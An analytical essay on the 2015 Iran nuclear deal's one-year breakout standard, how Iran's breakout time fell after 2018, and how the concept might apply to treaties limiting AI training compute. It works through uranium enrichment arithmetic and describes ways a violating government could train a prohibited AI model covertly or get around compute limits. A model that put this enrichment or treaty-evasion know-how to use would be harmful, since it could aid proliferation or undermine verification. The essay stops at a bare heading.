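On the opposite view, the first response would be an air strike instead of a Security Council vote. Kerry told the Senate that if Iran openly broke out, sanctions would not "make the difference" and the United States would probably respond immediately. Crisis Group noted that American forces were already in the Persian Gulf and could strike within days, with or without international approval, so it saw little practical difference between breakout times of six and 24 months. Iran's breakout time had also been under six months for about four years, and Iran had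 not built a bomb.

François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, doubted that extra time would help diplomats either. In The National Interest's *Iran Talks*, he asked why governments that couldn't organise a proper response in two months would succeed in six.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* put the danger point at a breakout time of around one month, on the grounds that governments would struggle to stop a breakout faster than the deal's 30-day dispute process. But a government could attack without finishing that process, and sanctions would take much longer than 30 days to work. The centre also treated a year as sufficient because the United States was comfortable with it, which assumes that the United States was right.

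### Which arguments hold up

The critics were right that the full sequence of confirmation, debate and sanctions could take a year. But their timetable was too pessimistic on two points, because they wrote four months before the deal was final. The final text limited disputes over access to 24 days and the procedure for restoring UN sanctions to 65, and it removed the need to persuade Russia and China. It could not shorten the time American agencies would take to trust their own evidence, or the time sanctions take to work.

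Their opponents were right about an open dash. Inspectors would have seen it within a couple of weeks, and the United States could have attacked well before Iran finished. But Crisis Group was wrong to treat 6 and 12 months as practically the same. The difference matters little only to a government that has already decided to bomb. As Menendez feared, six months would have given sanctions almost no chance to work before the president had to choose between war and a nuclear-armed Iran. Levi's figures also weaken Nicoullaud's argument, since two months may not be enough to protect allies from a counterattack, let alone to see whether sanctions are working. Nicoullaud still had a point that governments unwilling to act would waste a longer period just as easily.

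A longer breakout time could not settle whether the United States would really have attacked. Texas Public Radio's *Lead negotiator on 2015 Iran nuclear deal weighs in on what's next* (2026) reported that in June 2026 American and Iranian officials were extending a ceasefire in a war between the two countries. That war came years after the United States had left the deal, so it is weak evidence of what a president would have done about a breach while the deal was in force.

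The critics' best argument is about small violations, because it doesn't depend on whether a year was long enough to respond. If Iran kept slightly more uranium than the deal allowed, inspectors might report it immediately. But the Security Council procedure would bring back all the old UN sanctions together, and few governments would end the whole deal over a few extra kilograms. Iran could then exceed the limit again, and each time its breakout time would fall a little further below a year.

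Einhorn had suggested ways to make a decision more likely. Congress could authorise force in advance if there were clear evidence that Iran was moving towards a bomb, and the Security Council could promise to meet urgently over a serious breach. Both ideas dealt with large violations. To respond to small ones, the parties would have needed to agree in advance on small penalties that would not put the deal at risk.

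## How Iran's breakout time fell after 2018

While all the parties observed the deal, Iran's breakout time stayed at about a year. Inspectors verified Iran's compliance from January 2016 to May 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, estimated the breakout time at close to the official 12 months.

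President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing from the deal, and he brought back American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, while the remaining parties failed to make up for the sanctions. On 8 May 2019 Iran began to abandon its commitments one by one. The Arms Control Association noted in 2020 that Iran had told the IAEA about its steps in advance and promised to reverse them if it got relief from sanctions.

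The table below shows how the published estimates then fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites American officials for the 2022 and 2025 figures. The television station KEYT reported the figures that Colin Kahl, by then back at the Pentagon, gave Congress in February 2023. The others come from the Arms Control Association, including its July 2024 paper *Constraining Iran’s Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA*, and from JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020).

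| Date | Breakout time | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 12 months | Kahl |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| September 2020 | About 4 months | JINSA |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Kahl |
| Early 2024 | About 1 week | Arms Control Association |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

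"As little as" a week was a minimum, and the officials were probably making different assumptions, so the rise between 2022 and 2023 doesn't mean that Iran had pulled back. A month after Kahl spoke, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, put the time at 10 to 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Stock, enrichment level and machines

Iran kept more uranium, enriched it further and ran better centrifuges. The standard enrichment formula can separate these effects. The first row below is the base case for the deal, with 5,060 IR-1s and the permitted 300 kilograms of gas. Each other row changes one factor, and none includes set-up time.

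| Change from the deal's limits | Work left for one bomb | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,880 SWU | 10.2 months |
| As much 3.67 percent uranium as needed | 1,725 SWU | 4.5 months |
| As much 20 percent uranium as needed | 460 SWU | 5 weeks |
| As much 60 percent uranium as needed | 113 SWU | 9 days |
| IR-2ms in place of the 5,060 IR-1s | 3,880 SWU | 1.8 months |

Iran's larger uranium stock explains most of the fall in breakout time up to 2020. The calculation in the second row requires about 665 kilograms of uranium, and by June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kilograms enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. It was also running more than 6,100 IR-1s, which would shorten the breakout time from 4.5 months to a little under four. The Arms Control Association gave a range of three to six months, partly because Iran had started several hundred advanced centrifuges and outsiders knew much less about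 their output.

Higher enrichment then cut Iran's breakout time from months to days. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent for the first time.

Uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach 90 percent because the centrifuges have already removed almost all the unwanted uranium. To reach 90 percent, they must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, and by 60 percent they have removed 988. By then they have also done about 98 percent of the separative work. They also have far less gas to process, since one bomb requires about 5.5 tons of natural uranium but less than 38 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent.

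A country could finish even sooner by wasting some material. If it accepted tails that still contained 20 percent uranium-235, it would use about 44 kilograms of its 60 percent uranium but need only 56 SWU, which the 5,060 IR-1s could supply in four and a half days.

By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. Even if all of them had been IR-1s, the formula gives just over two days if no material is wasted, so most of the week in the official estimate was presumably for set-up and losses. By then, better centrifuges did little to shorten the time needed to make material for a first bomb. They mattered more for how fast Iran could build up its stock and how small a hidden plant could be. About 270 IR-2ms, at 5 SWU a year each, could turn uranium enriched to 60 percent into material for a bomb in a month.

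### Why the old limits would no longer give a year

Iran could have undone much of this by removing the new centrifuges and diluting its uranium or sending it abroad. But its engineers had learned to enrich to 60 percent and to run advanced centrifuges on a large scale. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that this knowledge could prevent a return to a one-year breakout time. By July 2022, State Department officials also thought that returning to the deal's limits would lengthen breakout time, but to less than a year (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

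The original estimate depended on which centrifuges Iran would use. Eric Brewer, a former official at the National Intelligence Council, argued in 2021 that Iran would probably have used less efficient ones without its new experience. Suppose Iran went back to 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kilograms of gas, then broke out and added 500 centrifuges a month. It would need about seven and a half months if it added IR-1s, or about four and a half if it added IR-2ms and could install them at the same pace.

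The Arms Control Association thought it "highly unlikely" that any agreement could restore a 12-month breakout time. This seems partly a judgement about what Iran would accept. Negotiators could in principle have offset Iran's knowledge by allowing it fewer machines and less uranium than in 2015. But the United States would then have been asking Iran for more than it had in 2015, after withdrawing from that deal.

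They would also have struggled to verify any new limit. Iran stopped the deal's extra inspections in February 2021 and removed the related monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA reported that it could never restore its record of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made. Without that record, nobody could tell whether Iran had, say, another thousand centrifuges in storage, so a cap of 5,060 would be much less useful.

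### What changed once the time was a week

Breakout time was now a week, and analysts had once allowed one to two weeks just to detect an open dash. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants almost daily, so they might well have noticed sooner. But Levi had put even the minimum notice needed for an American attack at two weeks.

As breakout time fell, even short gaps in inspectors' access became dangerous. On 14 April 2024, the day after it attacked Israel with missiles, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran could cite security fears in the same way to get a few days' head start. That would hardly matter if breakout took a year, but it could be half the time needed for a one-week breakout.

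Attention therefore moved to the time Iran would need to build a weapon. In 2015 American intelligence agencies had estimated this at a year, but Iran could have done the work while enriching uranium, so the total was also about a year. Once enrichment took only a week, building the weapon accounted for almost all of the delay. A State Department official still estimated about a year in April 2022. Milley said "several months" in March 2023, without explaining his assumptions. The Congressional Research Service says that, according to IAEA reports, Iran did not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system. Governments had to rely much more on intelligence than on inspectors to follow Iran's work on a weapon.

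Iran's estimated breakout time barely changed between March 2022, when it was about a week, and May 2025, when it was slightly less. Yet by November 2024 Iran had enough material, if enriched further, for more than a dozen weapons. In 2025 American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so a government that looked only at breakout time would have thought a bomb was imminent for three years.

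Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. There was no public evidence that Iran had begun to break out. Inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June, when the plant was enriching uranium to the same levels as before, up to 60 percent.

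### What outsiders know since the strikes

The IAEA last verified Iran's stocks on 17 May 2025. Iran then had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, almost 50 percent more than in the agency's February report, according to Fortune (2025). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms on 13 June, the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs.

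The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In early September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month. European governments had triggered the deal's procedure for restoring them because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, cooperated fully with inspectors or clarified what had happened to its uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The sanctions froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals. In response, Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, which it formally ended in November.

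Those sanctions came back more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits, and three months after the bombing. The procedure for restoring them was quick, as its designers had intended, but governments had waited years to use it.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, two days after a round of talks in Geneva. The heaviest fighting ended in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran reaffirmed in a June memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. But inspectors did not return to the bombed sites. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

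In November Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors could not account for the 440.9 kilograms or for another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day of the first attack, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported. Iran refuses to resume normal inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. On 1 December Trump said the United States could end the conflict "as soon as we want to end it", according to JNS's *Trump* (2026).

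Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said in March that its enriched uranium lay under rubble. If they are right and Iran has no working centrifuges, it would first have to dig out the uranium and build a plant. If Iran has moved some of the uranium to a hidden site with a few hundred advanced centrifuges, its breakout time might be about a month.

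### Why the one-year standard did not last

Supporters of the deal can argue that the measure worked and that politics ended it. While the limits applied, breakout time was about what the negotiators had promised. It began to fall only after the United States left the deal, and inspectors reported Iran's violations as they happened. In 2020 the Arms Control Association thought that these violations, which were open and reversible, supported Iran's claim that it was pressing for sanctions relief.

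Another view is that a standard that depends on continued consent was always fragile. JINSA objected that the deal put no physical barrier in the way of Iran reversing its commitments at will. This overstates the case, since Iran needed more than a year of open violations to cut its breakout time to about four months. But only Iran's own choice kept it from starting those violations. An American president was also free to leave the deal, which is one reason JINSA wanted any new agreement to be a treaty.

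The limits would also have expired. The Congressional Research Service expected breakout time to begin shrinking after January 2026, when the first limits on Iran's enrichment capacity were due to end. JINSA, like Obama, expected it to fall towards zero as the remaining limits ended. But breakout time was down to about a week by March 2022, almost four years before the cap on Iran's centrifuges was due to end, so expiry doesn't explain the fall.

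Both views fit the facts, but the second matters more to anyone who wants to copy the standard. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the breakout figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". But the figure did not measure how long the limits would last. They collapsed in less than three years without Iran rushing to produce material for a bomb, and governments that had wanted a year's warning of a breakout failed to restore them in that time.

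## Deciding what counts as breakout in AI

In the Iran negotiations, breakout time meant how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from its declared uranium stock and known centrifuges. An AI agreement would have to define its own starting point and endpoint. The parties would need to agree on whose chips count, which models a violator already has, and what kind of model completes a breakout. They would also need to say whether they are estimating breakout time for an open violation or a hidden one.

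### Whose chips, and which models

A company that breaks out alone has only its own chips, but a government could take over the chips of every company on its territory, so a country's starting stock should include all of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that makes each government responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government could use its power of compulsory purchase to gather private chips at monitored sites, and it could presumably use the same power to break out.

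Breakout time also depends on countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. So breakout time under an agreement differs by country, and the parties would have to plan around the shortest.

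A party's existing models are like Iran's enriched uranium because both are work already done. Iran's permitted stock saved it about a fifth of the work for a first bomb. A strong model could save a violator much more. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, and had published the weights of many of them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the best open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Everyone therefore starts from at least the best published model.

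The leading companies start further ahead because they keep their best weights private and use some models only internally. According to one estimate from September 2026, open models are six to eight months behind. An inspector who counted only released models would miss part of that lead and overestimate the breakout time.

### A limit on training compute

One way to define the forbidden thing is by the size of the training run. The MIRI draft does this with the following limits:

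| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it first, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The separate limit on further training covers models that are already public. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from changing them on a large scale. The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run on them would take two years to reach the banned size.

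The ban would start below the size of training runs that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The proposed limit is low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because better methods will keep making runs of the same size more productive. The proposal cites precedents from arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships they already had.

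Proponents of compute limits would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training is easier to define and count. There was also a good technical reason to expect this number to be related to ability. As developers used more compute, a model's errors in predicting its training data fell at a predictable rate, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains.

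Counting operations still needs careful rules. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, so the draft counts in two ways and uses the larger total. Its limits apply to each run, but its definitions leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. Without a rule that combines them, a developer could stop at 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, call the result a new starting point and begin again.

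### Why the limit is not the end of the clock

Crossing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would break the agreement but would hardly complete a breakout. DeepSeek-V3 took well over that much compute to train and anyone can download it, so a party that secretly trained a similar model would gain very little. Breakout time measured only to the legal limit would be very short and almost useless as a measure of danger.

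The Iran deal banned enrichment above 3.67 percent, but breakout time was the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon at about 90 percent. An AI agreement would likewise need a second threshold above its legal limit, set at the amount of training compute that the parties believe could produce a dangerous model. Suppose the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the second threshold were 10<sup>27</sup>. A violator training a model from scratch would still have 99.9 percent of the training left when it crossed the limit, which would give inspectors useful warning.

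The MIRI draft has no such second figure. It describes breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build it. That presumption makes sense in a treaty because it spares inspectors an argument about motives, but it doesn't help anyone calculate how much time is left.

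### How well compute tracks danger

A large training run can be harmless, and the draft allows its technical body to approve runs above the limit for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. A dangerous model below the limit is a more serious problem. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, writes that training limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the limit are not dangerous.

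*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways for a developer to get around the second condition. It can fine-tune a smaller model (train it a little further for some purpose), reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a model it has already trained. It can also use more inference, the computing that a finished model does to produce an answer. A capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would bring the training run down to the MIRI limit. The legal thresholds that the paper reviews, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, count only the computing used in training.

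The limit on further training also has a gap. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 1 percent is 10<sup>23</sup>, which is the draft's limit. Ordinary fine-tuning of such a model would therefore stay legal, which is safe only if the model is not already close to dangerous. Sara Hooker, a critic of these thresholds quoted in the same paper, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

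A broader measure could include both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, so a tenfold increase in either would add a fixed amount to the total. But the parties would have to agree on the weights, and inspectors would have to record how heavily people use each model as well as how developers trained it.

Barnett gives a reason to think that inference is a smaller problem than it looks. A model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This argument holds only if the amount of inference is large. Compute is therefore an imperfect guide to danger, but inspectors can check it before the forbidden model exists, which is an advantage that is hard to replace.

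### A dangerous capability

The other way to define the forbidden AI is by what it can do. A September 2026 proposal adapted from the Iran deal defines breakout time as the time until an AI gains either of two abilities. One is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help. The other is the ability to help someone attack people with biological weapons, for example by designing a new virus.

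The proposal's main idea is that a permitted model must be both harmless and far enough from a dangerous one to leave others time to react to a violation. A model 80 percent of the way to being dangerous might do no damage itself but leave a violator too close to stop. The author expects the last stretch to go fastest, because each new model speeds up work on the next.

Gan's model of a pause illustrates how large this effect could be. It follows AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this progress takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half and only three for the second. If the parties froze AI at the halfway point, the leader would be about three months from the end. These numbers come from an assumed scenario rather than measurement, but in any model with strong acceleration,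 much less than half the time would remain at the halfway point.

The September proposal asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author mainly wants to be confident that the actual time is at least one year, so that slow institutions can react, but admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary. The target needs a wide margin of error because AI progress is hard to predict. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

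In both of those examples, the estimate is three times the true breakout time. With the same error, a two-year target, the lower end of the range, would leave only eight months, short of the year the author wants. A three-year target would leave exactly one year. Either target would also be hard to meet today. The author thinks full self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace, so freezing today's best models would not be enough unless violators also had far fewer chips.

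#### Finding out too late

Capabilities are closer than compute to what people fear, but they make a poor threshold for breakout. If nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, a test can establish the violation only once the model exists and breakout has already happened. Other governments could demand that the violator delete the model, but Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove that every copy was gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may also run on a few, so hiding it would be easy compared with building it.

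Testing models during training would help. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could ask for copies of an unfinished model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. But this works only for runs the developer has declared, and a violator would not declare the run that broke the agreement.

The parties would also argue about definitions. Even a textbook can help someone make a biological weapon in some small way, so they would have to decide how much help is too much. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop a model that could. He also includes any model that someone could modify to do either. This broad definition is reasonable because a model that automates AI research could soon lead to one that is dangerous in itself, but it makes it harder to tell when breakout has occurred.

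In August 2026, Barnett put no existing system in that category. A few weeks later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6. According to the September proposal, GPT-6 could not improve itself unaided but would greatly speed up work towards a model that could. That might already be enough to meet Barnett's definition.

### Catching up with a rival

In Gan's model, a breakout succeeds when the trailing country catches up with a leader that has kept its promise to stop, so Gan doesn't have to name a dangerous level. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

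This definition suits two governments that mainly fear losing to each other. They could compare their best models without agreeing on what would be catastrophic. But a follower that catches up may still not finish first. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Overtaking would matter only if the follower could do something with its temporary lead.

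The definition also fails when the leader cheats, because the leader has nobody to catch up with. Gan has to assume a 12-month window for that case. Between countries of equal ability, he finds that an agreement can hold only if a violator needs a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. Whether a seven-month lead would be decisive depends on what the more advanced AI could do.

The most workable definition would combine compute and capability. The agreement would set a compute limit that inspectors can check. The parties would name the capability they fear, estimate the smallest training run that might produce it, and measure breakout time to the end of that run. The estimate would be rough, so the September proposal's wide margin makes sense even if one rejects its exact target. The parties would also have to revise the estimate as methods improved.

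### Open and hidden routes

In an overt breakout, a government might expel the inspectors and put every declared chip to work on one training run, so it would start with a very large stock. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

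For a covert breakout, the starting stock is whatever a party could hide. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to conceal because of its size and the electricity it uses. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cautious estimate of covert breakout time should therefore assume a hidden stock of at least 1,000 chips, perhaps several thousand. It should also assume that the violator has copied the best model weights it could get.

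A violator could also combine the routes by secretly training a model on declared chips, since the same chips can both run existing models and train new ones. Inspectors could have seen Iran changing the pipes in a declared plant, but a data centre can switch to training without any visible change. If monitoring cannot distinguish training from inference, the calculation for the covert route should also include part of the declared stock.

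### How chips differ from uranium

Unlike the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb, which stays fixed, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a little over four years from now at the slowest rate, or about 14 months from now at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

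This difference is the biggest problem for a fixed definition of breakout. If the parties defined breakout as reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and never changed that threshold, the official breakout time would stay the same while the real one shrank.

Enrichment also uses up its raw material, so a second bomb takes as much natural uranium as the first. Centrifuges and chips can both be reused, but an AI developer can also reuse its training data. An AI agreement therefore cannot limit production by capping a stock of material, as the Iran deal did with its 300-kilogram limit, and can only limit the machines and what they do.

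Iran would have needed another year or so to make material for a second bomb, but a developer that has trained one prohibited model can copy the file and run as many copies as its chips can support.

Uranium enrichment is also easier to check afterwards than AI training. Inspectors can weigh the feed, the product and the waste to see whether any uranium is missing, or test a site for traces of it. A finished training run leaves only records, which the developer controls unless inspectors kept their own during the run.

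According to the September proposal, acceleration is another difference between uranium and AI, because having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. That is true of quantity but less so of enrichment, where the last step, from 60 to 90 percent, is by far the quickest. Enriched uranium reduces the remaining work by a calculable amount but does not make the centrifuges faster. A better AI model, by contrast, can improve the process itself by helping researchers find better training methods. This changes both the remaining work and the speed, and nobody has a formula for how much.

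### Whether the nuclear model fits at all

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that these differences are too great. It first objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of splitting the atom in world politics is the bomb. Limits on AI would therefore affect hospitals, banks and armies at once, making them much more burdensome than limits on centrifuges and giving governments more reason to refuse. The paper says less about how to define breakout once governments have decided that the danger justifies limits.

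The second objection is that AI has no input that a few countries can keep from everyone else. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and one Dutch company makes the machines it relies on, but smugglers have already taken many Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls can only delay when a country's competitors catch up.

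That is a strong argument against trying to deny a technology forever, but breakout time only measures how long it would take to get it. No one fully controlled uranium enrichment either, since Iran had built thousands of centrifuges from a copied design, yet while the 2015 deal lasted, it kept breakout time at several times its earlier length. Leaks in the chip supply make the starting stock uncertain, and the parties would have to allow for that, but the calculation is still worth doing.

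The third, more fundamental objection is that AI may have no threshold equivalent to acquiring a nuclear weapon. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. AI becomes more useful by degrees. If it also becomes more dangerous by degrees, no single model marks the end of a breakout, and a government would have no clear moment at which to respond. AI Frontiers recommends building on bodies that set standards for safe use, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies would suit products that companies want to sell openly, but they would do little about a government training a forbidden model in secret.

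People who want to borrow from the nuclear model generally think there is a threshold, even if they cannot say where it is. Scher and colleagues treat the creation of even one superintelligence as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, which would make the threshold sharper than the one for bombs. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. The most plausible threshold is AI self-improvement, because the pace of progress could change once people were no longer needed to improve AI, though nobody has yet shown that the change would be abrupt.

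Defining breakout for nuclear weapons also required a convention. Analysts disagreed about how much uranium one bomb needed, but they settled on a conventional quantity so that they could compare estimates. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise settle on a conventional model size, provided they treated it as a working figure and not as the point where danger begins.

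## Calculating the time from a stock of chips to a prohibited model

Once the parties have agreed on a conventional model size, they can work out how long a given stock of chips would take to train a model of that size. The formula is much simpler than the one for uranium:

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Useful FLOP are the operations that train the model. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The examples below assume about 40 percent of this speed, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second.

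### One training run

A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents does 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful FLOP per second. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the legal limit in the MIRI draft treaty, would take 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 145 days. The 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> figure is a placeholder for the second threshold, the size of run that the parties think could produce a dangerous model.

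With 16 chips, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, the smaller run would take about 5 years and the larger one almost 2,500 years. With a million chips, the smaller run would take 42 minutes and the larger one two weeks.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues give two years rather than five for 16 chips. Their figure implies about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP per second per chip. An H100 can reach that if it uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which roughly double its rated speed, and if half of that doubled speed is useful. They make the same assumption when estimating the cost of training runs.

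A real training run suggests a lower speed. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said that DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.576 million assumed a price of $2 an hour for each chip, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so each chip did roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second. DeepSeek used H800s, a degraded version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls, so 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> seems fair for an H100. The larger run on 100,000 chips would take 193 days at DeepSeek's speed and 58 days at the speed assumed in the treaty paper.

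Stocks of this size already exist. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. China therefore had about 2 million, and a government that seized half of them would have the million chips in the example.

Training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are no longer unusual either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If leading companies can already train models of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without disaster, the dangerous size may be larger. A run ten times as large would take ten times as long, so 100,000 chips would need four years, but a million would need only 145 days.

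### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful run by a developer who already knows what to do. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure did not include the hundreds of experiments that led to its final run, or the fine-tuning afterward. Counting only the final run would underestimate the breakout time.

How much time the experiments add depends on how much the violator has to discover. If it can follow a published recipe, it may need only a few trial runs. If it wants to build something new, the experiments could easily use more compute than the final run. If they use four times as much, including runs that fail halfway, 100,000 chips would need about two years in total instead of 145 days.

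After the main run, a developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions or reasons through problems. Ordinary fine-tuning adds little computation, but training a model to reason can add much more. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, compared with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V3 alone. Both numbers are rounded, so the true difference could be well under a third. This stage can also take longer than its amount of computation suggests, because the model has to finish long attempts at a problem before the developer's software can grade them.

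The chips also need electricity and fast connections. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. If a government used chips in several cities for one run, the chips would exchange data more slowly and each would do less useful work. If this halved the useful speed of a million chips, the two-week run would take four weeks. A hidden project might also have to build its data centre first.

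The violator also needs data and people. Much of the text that developers use is public, but they also use exercises and computer environments in which a model can practise tasks, and making these takes skilled work. Few people know how to run a very large training job, and a secret project would have to hire some of them without raising questions among their former colleagues.

Money is less of an obstacle, at least for a government. The larger run takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million at the hourly price in DeepSeek's estimate. Even if experiments cost four times as much as the run, the total would be $3.5 billion.

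### Preparation within the rules

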